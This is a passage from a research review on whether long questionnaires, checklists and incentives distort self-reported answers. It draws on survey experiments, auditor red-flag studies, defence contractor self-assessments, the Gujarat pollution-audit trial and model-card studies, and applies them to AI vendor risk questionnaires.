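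Length has a much clearer effect on whether people take part. In the Cochrane review *Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires*, which combines 72 postal trials with about 85,000 participants, shorter questionnaires raised the odds of a reply by 58%. If 30% of people would return the long version, about 40% would return the short one. However, the trials varied widely, and content often changes along with length. In *Factors Influencing Response Rates in National Internet-Based Questionnaires*, Birkeland, Haakonsson and Möller (2026) sent Danish men 30 versions of a survey about prostate-cancer testing. The shortest version had a response rate of 33%, and the longest 27%. But some versions also contained more distressing stories, and after adjustment for this and other factors, the difference between the shortest and longest versions was no longer statistically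 clear.

A questionnaire's length can only deter people from taking part if they know about it. Sandelin (2022), in *Effects of questionnaire length*, notes that several web experiments found no effect on participation when the invitation didn't mention length, while others found that a longer announced time reduced participation. Commitment also affects how much length matters. *Strategies to improve retention in randomised trials* covers people already enrolled in a medical study, who were only about 4% more likely to return a short questionnaire than a long one, a difference that may be due to chance.

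In Galesic and Bosnjak's web survey in Croatia, fewer people started when they expected a longer survey. Hanson and colleagues report that those who did start gave faster, shorter and more uniform answers to later questions, and Revilla and Hoehne (2020) add that they left more of the late questions blank.

### Splitting one form into several

If late answers are worse but cutting questions loses information, one possible compromise is to split the form. In a *matrix design*, each respondent gets a random subset of the questions, and the researcher combines the answers to estimate results for the whole population. In a *modular design*, everyone answers all the questions, but in several short sittings.

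Experiments with splitting up long surveys have had disappointing results so far. Hanson and colleagues describe two of them. In the European Values Study, Luijkx and colleagues (2021) found similar response rates for the full questionnaire and the matrix versions. Peytchev and colleagues (2020) found a higher response rate for a single 30-minute survey than for two 15-minute parts, perhaps because a second part gives people a second chance to drop out.

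The main reason to split a form is to get better answers, and response rates don't show whether that happened. In 2017, Peytchev and Peytcheva evaluated split questionnaires as a way to reduce measurement error. Splitting the form, known as a matrix design, gives each person fewer questions, which should reduce both tiredness and the temptation to dodge follow-up questions.

A matrix design is better for learning about a population than about a single vendor. A regulator that wants to know how many hospitals record when staff overrule an AI system could send each hospital 50 of 250 questions and still get a fair estimate. It would learn less about how answers relate to each other, because only about one hospital in 25 would receive any given pair of questions. But if a buyer is deciding about one vendor, and that vendor never receives the question about outside testing, the buyer can only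 guess the answer from other vendors' answers.

Separate sittings fit AI forms better because a vendor that wants a contract has a reason to come back for the second part. But companies already tend to spread the work among several people, so the gain may be small.

### Why the results differ

The table sets the main experiments side by side.

| Experiment | What differed | Kind of question | Result |
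|---|---|---|---|
| Jeong and colleagues, in person | Sections came up to 30 minutes later | Recall, with follow-ups | 10–64% fewer items per extra hour, where the effect was clear |
| Ambler and colleagues | Household member came one place later | Recall, with follow-ups | 2.2% fewer jobs |
| Abay and colleagues | Food questions came 15 minutes later | Recall, yes or no | Variety score 8–17% lower |
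| Laajaj and Macours | Order of three long parts | Tests and ratings | No clear loss of consistency |
| Hanson and colleagues | 182 or 274 questions | Mainly opinions and ratings | No clear loss of quality |
| Sahlqvist and colleagues | 15 or 24 pages | Habits and opinions | 5.8% or 9.8% blank, but the questions differed |

Much of the disagreement between the Austrian and Liberian experiments is a matter of scale. The long Austrian form added about 15 minutes. At the hourly rate that Jeong and colleagues found for fixed lists, that would lead to a loss of roughly 3% to 5%. If skipped questions in Austria had risen at that rate, the average would have gone from 3.20 to about 3.3, but it actually went to 3.38. Even a rise of 17%, the top of the Ethiopian range, would have been within the margin of error. This comparison is rough, because forgetting to mention a food isn't the same as skipping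 a question, but the Austrian experiment could have missed an effect as large as the ones in Africa.

The kind of question also matters. People given the long Austrian form presumably reached the values questions about 15 minutes later than people given the short one. Their answers were just as varied, although the same delay mattered in Ethiopia. Deciding whether success is important to you takes little memory, while remembering every food or every relative's job takes more effort. The Austrian form also had few follow-up questions, so answering "no" saved little time, whereas in Ghana and Liberia a full answer made the interview longer.

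The Austrian result may also reflect who chose to respond. In the shuffling experiments, people couldn't choose whether a section came early or late. The Austrian households could see the announced length before deciding whether to take part, and more than 60% didn't respond. People unwilling to answer questions for 50 minutes would mostly be missing from the long-form group. About one in nine of the short-form respondents would presumably have refused the long form, and if they answered carelessly, they would make the short form look worse than it was. To hide a true reduction of half a skipped question per person, they would each have to skip about 4.5 more questions than everyone else. That is possible, since the number of skips varied a great deal from person to person.

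Every household in the Austrian experiment got €5 in cash with the first letter, and respondents received a voucher for €10 or €25 when they finished. The effect of length didn't depend on the size of the voucher, but since everyone was paid, the experiment can't show how people would treat a long form they weren't paid to complete.

How long people can answer well depends on how they are answering and what they have to remember. The Austrian forms took about 45 and 60 minutes, and the shuffled sections in Liberia and Malawi began later than that, so those results alone would suggest that people cope well for the first hour and then fade. But in Ethiopia, a typical phone call lasted about 26 minutes, and answers had already got worse by the middle. A caller can't see that someone is tiring or distracted by a child, while a person filling in a form alone can take a break.

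The two sets of results are compatible. Asking people to recall a long list late in an interview loses information, while removing 92 questions from a well-designed opinion survey produces little improvement detectable in an experiment of this size.

### What carries over to AI forms

AI risk questionnaires contain both kinds of question. A request to list every outside model in a product, and then give the version, supplier and test results for each, resembles the questions about jobs in Ghana. A request to rate the maturity of the company's AI governance from 1 to 5 is more like the Austrian opinion questions. If the household results carry over, a long form should do the most harm to lists of models, data sources, subcontractors and past incidents. This loss matters because a buyer can't easily reconstruct such lists from outside.

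How far these results apply to AI risk questionnaires is uncertain, because companies answer under different conditions. The respondents in Liberia and Malawi answered from memory, in one sitting, with an interviewer waiting. A compliance officer can look things up or ask colleagues, and if she gets tired she can continue the next day. Jeong and colleagues recommend short breaks before important questions but didn't test them, so the benefit of a pause is unknown even for households.

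Tired interviewers may also have caused part of the measured decline, and a web form has no interviewer. Jeong and colleagues couldn't separate interviewer fatigue from respondent fatigue, since the interviewer and respondent start and finish together. Ambler and colleagues looked for signs of interviewer fatigue in Ghana. Interviewers recorded fewer jobs in the second half of their assignments, but the decline from one household member to the next was no steeper then or in interviews later in the day. This suggests that respondents caused most of that decline.

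The household experiments can't show how fatigue affects respondents who want to look good. A farmer in Malawi had no contract that depended on how many goats she reported. For a vendor, as the previous section explained, the quickest answer is often the flattering one. Fatigue could therefore lead the vendor to claim too many controls and report too few incidents, and both errors would make the product seem safer. An experiment that counts only omissions would miss the overstated controls.

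The firmest findings in this literature are about participation, and they matter least when a vendor must complete the form to make a sale. The vendor is then more like a patient already enrolled in a trial, and will probably return the form whatever its length. These findings matter more for voluntary schemes such as the G7's Hiroshima reporting form, which developers can decline to complete. A shorter form might bring in more developers, and those could be the ones outsiders know least about.

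Research on how businesses answer forms consists largely of interviews and visits, such as those by Willimack and Nichols and by Bavdaz. No one seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigned companies a long or short risk form and then checked the answers against company records. A large buyer could run the Liberian design cheaply by randomising the order of its questionnaire's sections for each of several hundred suppliers. If suppliers reported fewer incidents when the incident section came last, fatigue would be the likely cause.

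If a section's position made no difference to the answers, this could mean that suppliers worked carefully throughout, or that they pasted in last year's answers, which would be the same wherever the section appeared. The buyer would have to compare some of the answers with current logs to tell which.

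## Experiments with auditors who used checklists

Readers can also draw wrong conclusions from accurate answers. Accounting researchers have studied this problem since the 1980s, because auditors have to judge from many facts how likely it is that a company's managers have falsified its accounts. Many auditors do this with a list of *red flags*, circumstances thought to accompany fraud, such as a managing director who dominates every part of the business.

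Like AI forms, these lists have grown. Moyes (2007), in *The Differences In Perceived Level Of Fraud-Detecting Effectiveness Of SAS No. 99*, counts 25 red flags in one American auditing standard and 42 in its replacement. Moyes also describes a 1986 study in which audit partners considered only a third of the red flags significant predictors of fraud.

### Less suspicion with a list

Pincus (1989), in *The efficacy of a red flags questionnaire for assessing the possibility of fraud*, asked auditors to rate the risk of fraud in case studies, some with a questionnaire and some without. The questionnaire made no clear difference when the company was honest, but when the company was fraudulent, auditors who used it rated the risk lower than those who didn't. According to Wood, in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, Pincus offered two explanations. The questionnaire may have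 led auditors to consider fewer of the relevant facts, or it may have made them balance good signs against bad ones while the other auditors concentrated on the bad.

Asare and Wright (2004) got a similar result in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools in a Fraud Setting*. They gave 69 auditors a case taken from a real fraud that the US securities regulator had pursued. Some auditors received a standard risk checklist and some didn't. Separately, some received a standard audit programme (a ready-made list of tests to run on the accounts), while others designed their own. Auditors with the checklist rated the risk of fraud lower, and those with the standard programme planned less effective tests.

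Asare and Wright used only a fraudulent company, so their experiment can't show whether the checklist made auditors worse at recognising fraud or just less suspicious of every company. In Pincus's case about an honest company, the questionnaire didn't clearly lower suspicion, which suggests that the checklist made auditors worse at recognising fraud.

A higher risk rating also didn't lead auditors to plan better tests, though it did make them more eager to consult a fraud specialist. Similarly, a buyer who spots a worrying answer on an AI questionnaire may know that something needs checking but not how to check it. The answer is then useful mainly if she can call in someone who knows how.

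### The dilution effect

One possible reason for these results is the dilution effect of irrelevant facts, mentioned earlier. *Implications of Seemingly Irrelevant Evidence in Audit Judgment* (Hackenbrack, 1992) tested this effect on auditors. The auditors read about a company, an event that raised or lowered its exposure to fraud, and working papers from the same year that were unrelated to fraud, then estimated how much the exposure had changed. In a separate task, they rated such events without the working papers.

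*A Reexamination of the Dilution of Auditor Misstatement Risk Assessments* (Perry, 2015) reports that the auditors' estimates moved less when they had also read the irrelevant papers. When the event raised the risk, irrelevant news, whether good or bad, lowered the estimate more than neutral material did, so bad news unrelated to fraud made the company look less fraudulent.

Seow (2009), in *Cue usage in financial statement fraud risk assessments*, measured how much irrelevant facts changed ratings of fraud risk. In Singapore, 107 people, nearly all of them company directors, and 119 accounting students rated the risk of fraud at an invented company from 0 to 10. They rated it again after reading four more facts that a panel of eight academics and auditors had unanimously judged irrelevant, such as that the company regularly gave money to charity. The directors' average rating fell from 5.50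 to 3.64 and the students' from 6.80 to 4.57, a drop of about a third in both groups.

Those falls probably overstate the effect. Nobody rated the company twice without reading new facts, so some of the change may come from being asked again. Some of the facts, such as a scheme that moved middle managers between jobs, may also have been relevant. Wood asked nine audit partners and managers about a similar scheme for junior managers. They gave it −2.0 on a scale from −5 to +5, meaning they thought it made fraud less likely, and she left it out of her experiment. Seow's directors gave their version almost exactly the same score.

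Perry found dilution again in an online experiment with 149 accounting professionals. Irrelevant facts lowered their risk ratings of high-risk clients and raised those of low-risk ones. Dilution brings the ratings of safe and unsafe cases closer together, much as equal weighting did in the earlier example of 95 irrelevant questions. This is worse than general optimism, because a reader who is too optimistic about every vendor can still rank them correctly.

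Psychologists disagree about what causes the dilution effect. *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode* (Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier, 2017) describes two explanations. In the first, people compare the company with their picture of a typical fraud, and every extra detail that isn't in that picture makes the match look worse. In the second, people assume that anyone who gives them a fact thinks it matters. If the second explanation is right, dilution could be a product of the laboratory, where participants trust the experimenter to give them only relevant facts.

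Eilifsen and colleagues prefer the first explanation for auditors, who sort relevant from irrelevant evidence every day. But the second explanation could easily apply to a risk questionnaire. A buyer who reads the answer to question 212 has some reason to think the answer matters, because someone at her company decided to ask the question.

Eilifsen and colleagues also tested a remedy by having some auditors work with frequencies, such as the number of companies out of a thousand, and others with probabilities. Using frequencies reduced the dilution, most clearly when the irrelevant facts were favourable, but didn't remove it. Irrelevant but favourable facts are also the padding that a vendor with something to hide would be most likely to supply.

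### Adding a checklist to irrelevant facts

A checklist might cure dilution by directing attention to what matters. Wood tested this with 140 auditors from four large firms, who had a little over three years' experience on average. They read about a textbook publisher and rated its fraud risk from 0 to 9. Some first received a checklist of 19 red flags and marked each one present or absent. Some also read six irrelevant facts, including that the company had cut one of its 11 holidays. In the riskier version of the case, managers' pay depended on aggressive sales targets and the chief executive's family held four of the seven board seats.

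| Average rating of fraud risk | Relevant facts only | Irrelevant facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier company, with checklist | 7.00 | 6.50 |
| Riskier company, without checklist | 6.07 | 6.60 |
| Safer company, with checklist | 5.58 | 4.82 |
| Safer company, without checklist | 5.61 | 5.37 |

Irrelevant facts lowered the ratings given by auditors with the checklist by an average of 0.63 points, but had no clear effect on the other auditors' ratings. Wood suggests that the checklist gave auditors a picture of a fraudulent company, and that they treated anything not in that picture as a sign of honesty. The evidence for a difference between the two groups is fairly weak, though, and would fall short of the usual standard if Wood hadn't predicted the direction of the difference.

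Wood concludes that the checklist impaired judgement, but her averages can also be read more favourably to the checklist. When auditors saw only relevant facts, those with the checklist rated the riskier company almost a point higher than those without it. Irrelevant facts removed this advantage but didn't leave the checklist group at a clear disadvantage. For the safer company, a lower rating wasn't necessarily a mistake.

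For a reader choosing between vendors, the gap between the two companies' ratings matters more than the level of either rating. Averaged over both sets of facts, auditors with the checklist rated the riskier company 1.55 points above the safer one, compared with 0.85 points for auditors without it. With only 15 to 20 people in each group, chance could explain the difference between the groups. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that the checklist made auditors worse at telling the two companies apart.

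Seow also gave some people a checklist of six red flags, three of which applied to the company. The checklist helped the students who knew least. Seow's statistical model implies that a student with well-below-average technical knowledge would find about 1.7 of the six real warning signs without the checklist and 2.9 with it. Students who knew more gained almost nothing.

The directors didn't find more warning signs with the list, and the most knowledgeable ones mistook more irrelevant facts for relevant ones (about half a fact more on average), although that result is borderline. Seow's explanation is that the list prompted experienced directors to think of their own theories about fraud, some of them wrong. An AI questionnaire may likewise help a purchasing officer who has never assessed a model but do little for a specialist.

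### Experience and time pressure

Experience of the task itself can protect a reader from irrelevant facts. Shelton (1999), in *The Effect of Experience on the Use of Irrelevant Evidence*, asked auditors whether a company was likely to stay in business. Irrelevant facts weakened the judgements of less experienced auditors but had no significant effect on those of managers and partners. Seow's directors had plenty of business experience, but most had presumably never worked as fraud examiners.

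Holding people responsible for their decisions has a less certain effect. Perry describes an experiment by Hoffman and Patton (1997), who told some auditors that they might have to defend their ratings before a panel. Those auditors gave higher fraud ratings overall, but irrelevant facts diluted their judgements just as much. However, Favere-Marchesi and Pincus, in *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (2006), found that accountability changed how often dilution occurred and how strong it was. Requiring a named person to sign off on an AI system may therefore make that person more cautious but no better at picking out the important answers.

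Glover (1997), in *The influence of time pressure and accountability*, found that auditors under time pressure were less affected by irrelevant information, apparently because they concentrated on what mattered most. The auditors judged eight short cases about the money that customers owed a company, then one long case that repeated the relevant facts from one of the short ones and added irrelevant material.

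But people in a hurry can also miss what they aren't looking for. In an experiment by Braun (2000) that Perry describes, auditors had to record possible errors in a company's inventory and notice signs of fraud. Time pressure didn't clearly harm their work on the inventory, but they did worse at noticing fraud. Similarly, a rushed reader of a vendor's questionnaire might do well on the five answers she was told to check but overlook an alarming remark in another.

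### Inspectors late in the day

Most of these experiments took less than an hour, while a real reviewer may read forms all day. The best field evidence on tired reviewers comes from food-safety inspectors, who also work through a list of possible violations. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) analysed about 12,000 inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey. Inspectors cited almost 4% fewer violations for each hour they had already spent inspecting that day. They also cited fewer when a visit was likely to keep them past their usual finishing time.

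Inspectors also look harder after visiting a place with poor or worsening hygiene. Ibanez and Toffel estimate that inspectors would cite 11% more violations if this effect doubled in strength and these effects of the daily schedule disappeared, so the 11% doesn't measure how many violations inspectors miss because of tiredness alone. Nobody assigned the inspection times at random, so the later kitchens may also have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed.

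The hourly decline is smaller than the 10% to 19% that Jeong and colleagues found when households answered from fixed lists, perhaps because inspectors are trained and get a break while travelling between sites. It would still be unfair to the first vendor if a buyer's risk team reviewed eight AI vendors in a day, since the last may look safer only because reviewers find fewer problems as the day goes on. The team could detect this by giving two reviewers the same files in opposite orders.

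### A checklist that saved lives, and one that didn't

The strongest evidence for checklists comes from surgery. Staff go through the 19 items on the World Health Organization's surgical checklist aloud, some before anaesthesia, some before the first cut and the rest before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, they confirm the patient's identity and count the sponges.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, followed about 7,700 patients at eight hospitals around the world. After the hospitals introduced the checklist, the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the rate of serious complications from 11% to 7%. A before-and-after comparison can include the effects of other improvements made at the same time. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) reduced that problem in *Effect of the World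 Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* by introducing the checklist to surgical departments in Norway in a random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%.

A much larger study in Canada found almost no benefit. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, before and after the hospitals adopted checklists. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Both changes could be due to chance, but a halving of deaths would have been clear with so many operations.

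Ontario's hospitals started with fewer deaths, which left less room for improvement. They also had to report publicly how often they used the checklist, and they reported using it almost every time, but a nurse can tick "sponges counted" on the form without counting them. In the first study, researchers helped the hospitals change how their teams worked, so the checklist may have been only one of the changes.

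### Actions to perform and signs to weigh

The surgical checklist and Wood's fraud checklist both have 19 items, so length can't explain why the surgical one has a much better record. The important difference is what users have to do. Each surgical item names a step that someone can carry out on the spot, so the remedy for a missed step is obvious, and nobody has to combine the 19 answers into a probability of death.

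A red flag is much harder to use. Honest companies can also grow quickly and carry a lot of debt, so an auditor who has ticked seven of 19 boxes still has to decide whether that suggests fraud. The usefulness of a sign can also change over time. In research publicised by NC State, Brazel examined 20 years of data and found that two of the benchmarks for spotting fraud were poor indicators and sometimes didn't work at all.

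Auditors assess fraud risk better when a tool helps them combine the warning signs. *Detecting Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Bourke and Van Peursem, 2004) describes a statistical model by Bell and Carcello that weights six factors, including rapid growth and managers who lied to the auditors or were evasive. The model's estimates of fraud risk were significantly more accurate than those of practising auditors. In a 1997 experiment by Eining, Jones and Loebbecke, auditors with a statistical model did better than those with a checklist or no aid, and auditors with an expert system, which also took them through the reasoning, did best.

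Bourke and Van Peursem note that models tend to flag many honest companies, and that auditors may then ignore the models. A simpler aid is to make auditors explain what a client's red flags mean together. In *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, auditors who had to link the red flags to the goals of the client's managers identified more of the relevant fraud risks.

AI questionnaires mix the two kinds of item. "Has someone tested the procedure for shutting the system down?" is about an action the vendor can take if the answer is no. The answer to "Does senior management support responsible AI?" is a sign that the buyer has to weigh. Where possible, a buyer could replace the second kind with the first, perhaps by asking for the date and result of the last shutdown test. Some important facts, such as a history of incidents, will always be signs, and those need weights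 or an expert reader.

We don't know how many signs a reader can handle. Most of the auditing experiments are more than ten years old, and they used short, mostly invented cases. They usually compared a list with no list, not a short list with a long one. Seow's six-item list and Wood's 19-item list were given to different people with different cases, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of length. But Seow's directors did not clearly benefit from a list of six red flags, so cutting a 300-question form to 50 won't help much if the reader still has to work out alone what the 50 answers mean together.

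## Self-reported answers compared with what inspectors found

False answers can mislead even a reader who weighs every answer perfectly, and finding out how common they are requires inspecting the respondents. The US Department of Defense has inspected hundreds of its contractors, who score themselves on a list of 110 security requirements. Most of those inspected did not meet all 110. They might have claimed too much because the list was long, they misunderstood it, or a high score helps to win contracts.

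### Defence contractors and their 110 requirements

The NIST requirements protect sensitive but unclassified information that contractors keep on their own computers. They cover subjects such as user authentication and incident response. A contractor scores 110 if it meets all of them and loses points for each one it misses. The lowest possible score is −203, according to the news site MeriTalk (2026), so a missed requirement lowers the score by nearly three points on average.

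For years the US Department of Defense relied mainly on *self-attestation*, an organisation's own statement that it meets a requirement, with no outside check. Its *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) gives every self-score a confidence level of "Low" because contractors produce the scores themselves. The medium and high levels require an assessment by government staff (Federal Register, 2020). By late 2024, government assessors had checked 357 organisations, according to the rule that established the department's certification programme, CMMC (Department of Defense, 2024).

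John Ellis, an official at the agency that does these assessments, described the early results in Federal News Network's *CMMC early adopter program to further spur vendor cyber actions*. Only around 25% of about 300 contractors met all 110 requirements. But Ellis said that many of the scores in the department's database, which covered about 20,000 companies, were "very, very, very high".

Some of the 75% may have scored themselves accurately, since a contractor that missed one requirement and admitted it would still have failed. The test has 110 requirements, and if companies missed an average of just 1.4 each, scattered at random, about three-quarters would fall short of full marks. Some companies did far worse, including one that Ellis placed "in the negative 200 range", near the bottom of the scale.

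The inspected companies weren't a random sample either. The department picks them partly for how critical their work is and what threats they face, so the 25% may not hold for other contractors. Ellis also didn't report the difference between each company's self-score and its inspected score, which would measure the error directly.

Self-reported and actual scores can be compared for at least one company, MORSE Corp. It claimed a score of 104 when its actual score was −142, according to *Your SPRS Score Is a First Impression* (2026), an article for defence contractors by DTC Inc. The company paid $4.6 million to settle the case under the False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government. Cases that end in a settlement are likely to be extreme, but a gap of 246 points implies dozens of wrong answers, far too many to blame on someone losing concentration near the end of the list.

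Other errors may be honest. The DoD Office of Inspector General selected 26 of 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million and examined the security controls at nine of them. According to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, the inspectors found that contractors didn't consistently meet the requirements. In an interview with Federal News Network (2026), Nick DelRosso of the government's assessment centre said contractors struggle most with multifactor authentication (logging in with more than a password) and government-approved encryption. Some products support the approved encryption only after someone switches on the right mode, so a manager who knows that the company encrypts its files could sincerely but wrongly claim that it meets this requirement. The question would be just as hard to answer correctly on a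 15-item form.

The department has a 15-item version for contractors that handle less sensitive information. It doesn't seem to have published the error rate per question for both lists. Those figures would give outsiders some rare evidence about whether length affects accuracy when real contracts are at stake, although the companies using the two lists also differ.

### Higher scores and less confidence

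In May 2026, Merrill Research surveyed 302 contractors for CyberSheath, a company that sells compliance services. MeriTalk reports that the average self-score was +51, up from +33 in 2025 and −12 in 2024. Over the same two years, among contractors with a score, the share who were extremely or very confident that it was accurate fell from 94% to 89% and then to 65%. The list had 110 requirements throughout, so its length can't explain either change.

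One possible reason is that contractors have been inflating their scores and know it. A more favourable explanation is that they were preparing for inspection. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) describes how, when Merrill did the survey, many contractors expected to need an outside assessment from November 10, 2026. A company that expects an inspector has a reason to recheck its evidence. It may fix some gaps, which raises its score, and also discover how little it can prove, which lowers its confidence. In that case, the 94% in 2024 may have been the more misleading figure.

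The survey can't settle this because nobody inspected the companies that took part. Only 67% of them had submitted a score. Confidence was far higher in another survey, Kiteworks' *273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps*, where 96% of contractors were confident that their score would hold up under scrutiny. Kiteworks considered only 29% able to back up the claim, but its test included having a government-authorised data platform, and Kiteworks sells a platform for exchanging sensitive data. The two surveys also worded their confidence questions differently, and "confident" is a lower bar than "very confident".

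On July 13, 2026, the department suspended the phase of CMMC that would have introduced outside assessments, but kept the self-assessments (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). Government research had suggested that the new requirements would drive many businesses out of defence work, according to *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (SC Media, 2026). *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (SC Media, 2026) reports that in September the department was still reviewing more than 1,100 responses from industry, over half of which supported the pause, and that government-led evaluations would continue in the meantime.

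Outside checks may account for less of the cost than this suggests. MeriTalk cites US Small Business Administration estimates that certification costs a small company $593,800 if it needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 if it can assess itself. If the two groups are otherwise similar, about two-thirds of the cost would remain without the outside assessor.

### Buyers who doubt the answers

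Private buyers rarely inspect their suppliers, so the evidence on ordinary vendor questionnaires is mostly opinion. *State of Third-Party Risk Management 2020*, by RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute, surveyed 154 people who manage supplier risk. About a third of their organisations assessed vendors on site, and most of those visited fewer than a tenth of their vendors.

In 81% of the organisations, at least three-quarters of vendors claimed to meet every requirement on the questionnaire. Yet only 14% of respondents were highly confident that vendors actually met them, and 34% said they believed the answers. Some answers may be true but uninformative. As RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute point out, a vendor that says it manages software vulnerabilities probably does, but perhaps not well enough to protect the buyer.

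Respondents distrusted the answers about equally, however many questions their organisations asked. If length were the main cause of bad answers, buyers with short questionnaires should have trusted the answers more. This is weak evidence, though, because only about a fifth of organisations asked more than 100 questions, which would be fewer than 30 of the 154 respondents. Buyers with riskier vendors may also choose longer questionnaires, and a buyer's trust in an answer is a poor measure of whether it is true.

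In the Cyentia Institute's *2024 State of Third-Party Risk Management*, only 4% of 112 security professionals were highly confident that vendors' answers matched reality. This figure isn't comparable with the 14% from 2020, because the earlier survey asked whether vendors met the requirements, not whether their answers were accurate. RiskRecon, which was involved in both surveys, sells security ratings as an alternative to questionnaires, and many of the 2020 respondents filled in the survey at workshops led by its experts. The surveys are good evidence that many buyers doubt the answers they collect, but they can't show how many of those answers are false.

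### Privacy labels on apps

Outsiders can check some of what developers say about their software by measuring it themselves. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to state in a privacy label what data each app collects and why. *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (Koch, Wessels et al., 2022) compared the labels of 1,687 apps from the German App Store with the data the apps sent. At least 276 of the apps, or about 16%, sent data that the developer hadn't declared. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers only opened the apps, and many apps send more data once someone logs in or uses them.

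A privacy label is much shorter than a typical vendor questionnaire, so brevity didn't prevent these errors. Developers have a reason to make an app look private, but some may not have known what data the app was sending, because apps often contain advertising or analytics code written by other companies. Similarly, an AI vendor that builds its product on another developer's model may confidently answer questions about training data or safety tests it has never seen.

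### Auditors paid by someone else

If answers are inaccurate because favorable ones are rewarded, then changing the reward should improve them even if the form stays the same. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested something very close to this. Factories there with high pollution potential must submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times to measure pollution. Normally the factory chooses and pays the auditor.

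*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment run with the state's pollution regulator, which tried a different system at about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The researchers assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' earned more.

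The other factories kept the usual system and paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the trial, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. Auditors reported that airborne particles were within the legal limit at 93% of these factories, and in a narrow band just below it at 73%. When the engineers repeated the measurements, they found only 19% in that band and 59% above the limit.

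Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. The published averages imply that auditors reported at most about 35% of true violations under the usual system and at most about 86% under the new one.

All the auditors used the same report format, which was fixed by regulation, so a shorter form can't explain the difference. Better auditors can't explain it either, because some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at factories that weren't paying them. The factories under the new system also cut their emissions, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

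The trial changed several things at once, and Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each contributed. The new fee was 45,000 rupees, nearly twice the usual price, so part of the improvement may have come from auditors being able to afford to do the work. An AI questionnaire can have a similar problem if it asks for the results of tests that nobody has paid to run. The new system also didn't make every auditor honest. Auditors working under it still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' measurements.

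Gujarat's regulator considered the audits so unreliable that its review of them was mostly a formality. Officials had good reason to ignore the paperwork, though an outsider might have thought they were overwhelmed by it. A buyer who skims a 300-item questionnaire may likewise be reacting to the quality of past answers as much as to their number.

The trial is also a warning about the outside assessments that the US has suspended. Under the 2024 rule, contractors hire their own assessors and can "shop for" them in an online marketplace. Assessors must be accredited, but Gujarat's usual system also had safeguards, including the threat of decertifying auditors who filed false reports. MeriTalk reports that 63% of surveyed contractors that had been through an outside assessment passed on the first attempt. They may simply have been well prepared, since nearly all had used outside help. The department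 could check whether assessors are too lenient by having its own staff repeat a random sample of the assessments.

### Answers that a buyer can check

This evidence doesn't prove that length is harmless. All the defence contractors worked from the same 110 requirements and all the Gujarat auditors from the same report, so neither case could have revealed an effect of length. Together with the privacy labels, they show that organisations can give badly wrong answers on forms of very different lengths. The Gujarat trial also shows that new incentives can correct many of those answers without removing any questions. A buyer who cuts a questionnaire from 300 items to 30 but still rewards every unverified "yes" may therefore still get unreliable answers.

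The Gujarat remedy depends on answers that someone else can check. The engineers could go back to the same chimney and measure the dust again. Some answers about AI systems can be checked too. If a vendor says an outside group has tested its system, the buyer can ask for the report and phone the testers. But a statement of intention, like the one about interpretability in CSIRO's question bank, gives the buyer almost nothing to check.

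The longer the questionnaire, the smaller the share of answers a buyer has time to check. Suppose a vendor has answered 10% of the questions falsely, and the buyer can check ten answers picked at random. She has a 66% chance of finding at least one false answer on a 300-item form and a 72% chance on a 30-item form, so she will probably catch the vendor either way. But if the vendor has lied only about the most important question, ten random checks would include that question 33% of the time on the short form and only 3% of the time on the long one. She could instead always check the most important questions, but to identify them she would need records of what later went wrong, such as insurance claims.

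## What studies of published model cards and system cards found

Few buyers have records linking vendors' answers to later incidents. But developers have published tens of thousands of model cards and system cards, so researchers can at least see which parts they fill in, which they leave out, and which claims an outsider can check.

Developers chose how long to make their model cards and system cards, and no study has randomly assigned some developers to write 20 pages and others to write 200. Companies with large safety teams run more tests and have more to report, so their cards would tend to be both longer and better even if length itself made the cards somewhat worse.

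### Missing sections in 32,000 model cards

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, studied model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In October 2022 it hosted 74,970 models. Only 32,111 (43%) had a model card, but those models accounted for about 90% of downloads.

The average card had 191 words. Most developers described how they had trained the model, but few wrote about its limitations or how well it performed. The cards of the 100 most downloaded models were longer and covered more.

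| | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 191 | 521 |
| Has a section on training | 74% | 81% |
| Has a section on limitations | 17% | 39% |
| Has a section on evaluation | 15% | 47% |
| Has a section on how to cite the model | 14% | 67% |
| Has a section on environmental impact | 2% | 9% |

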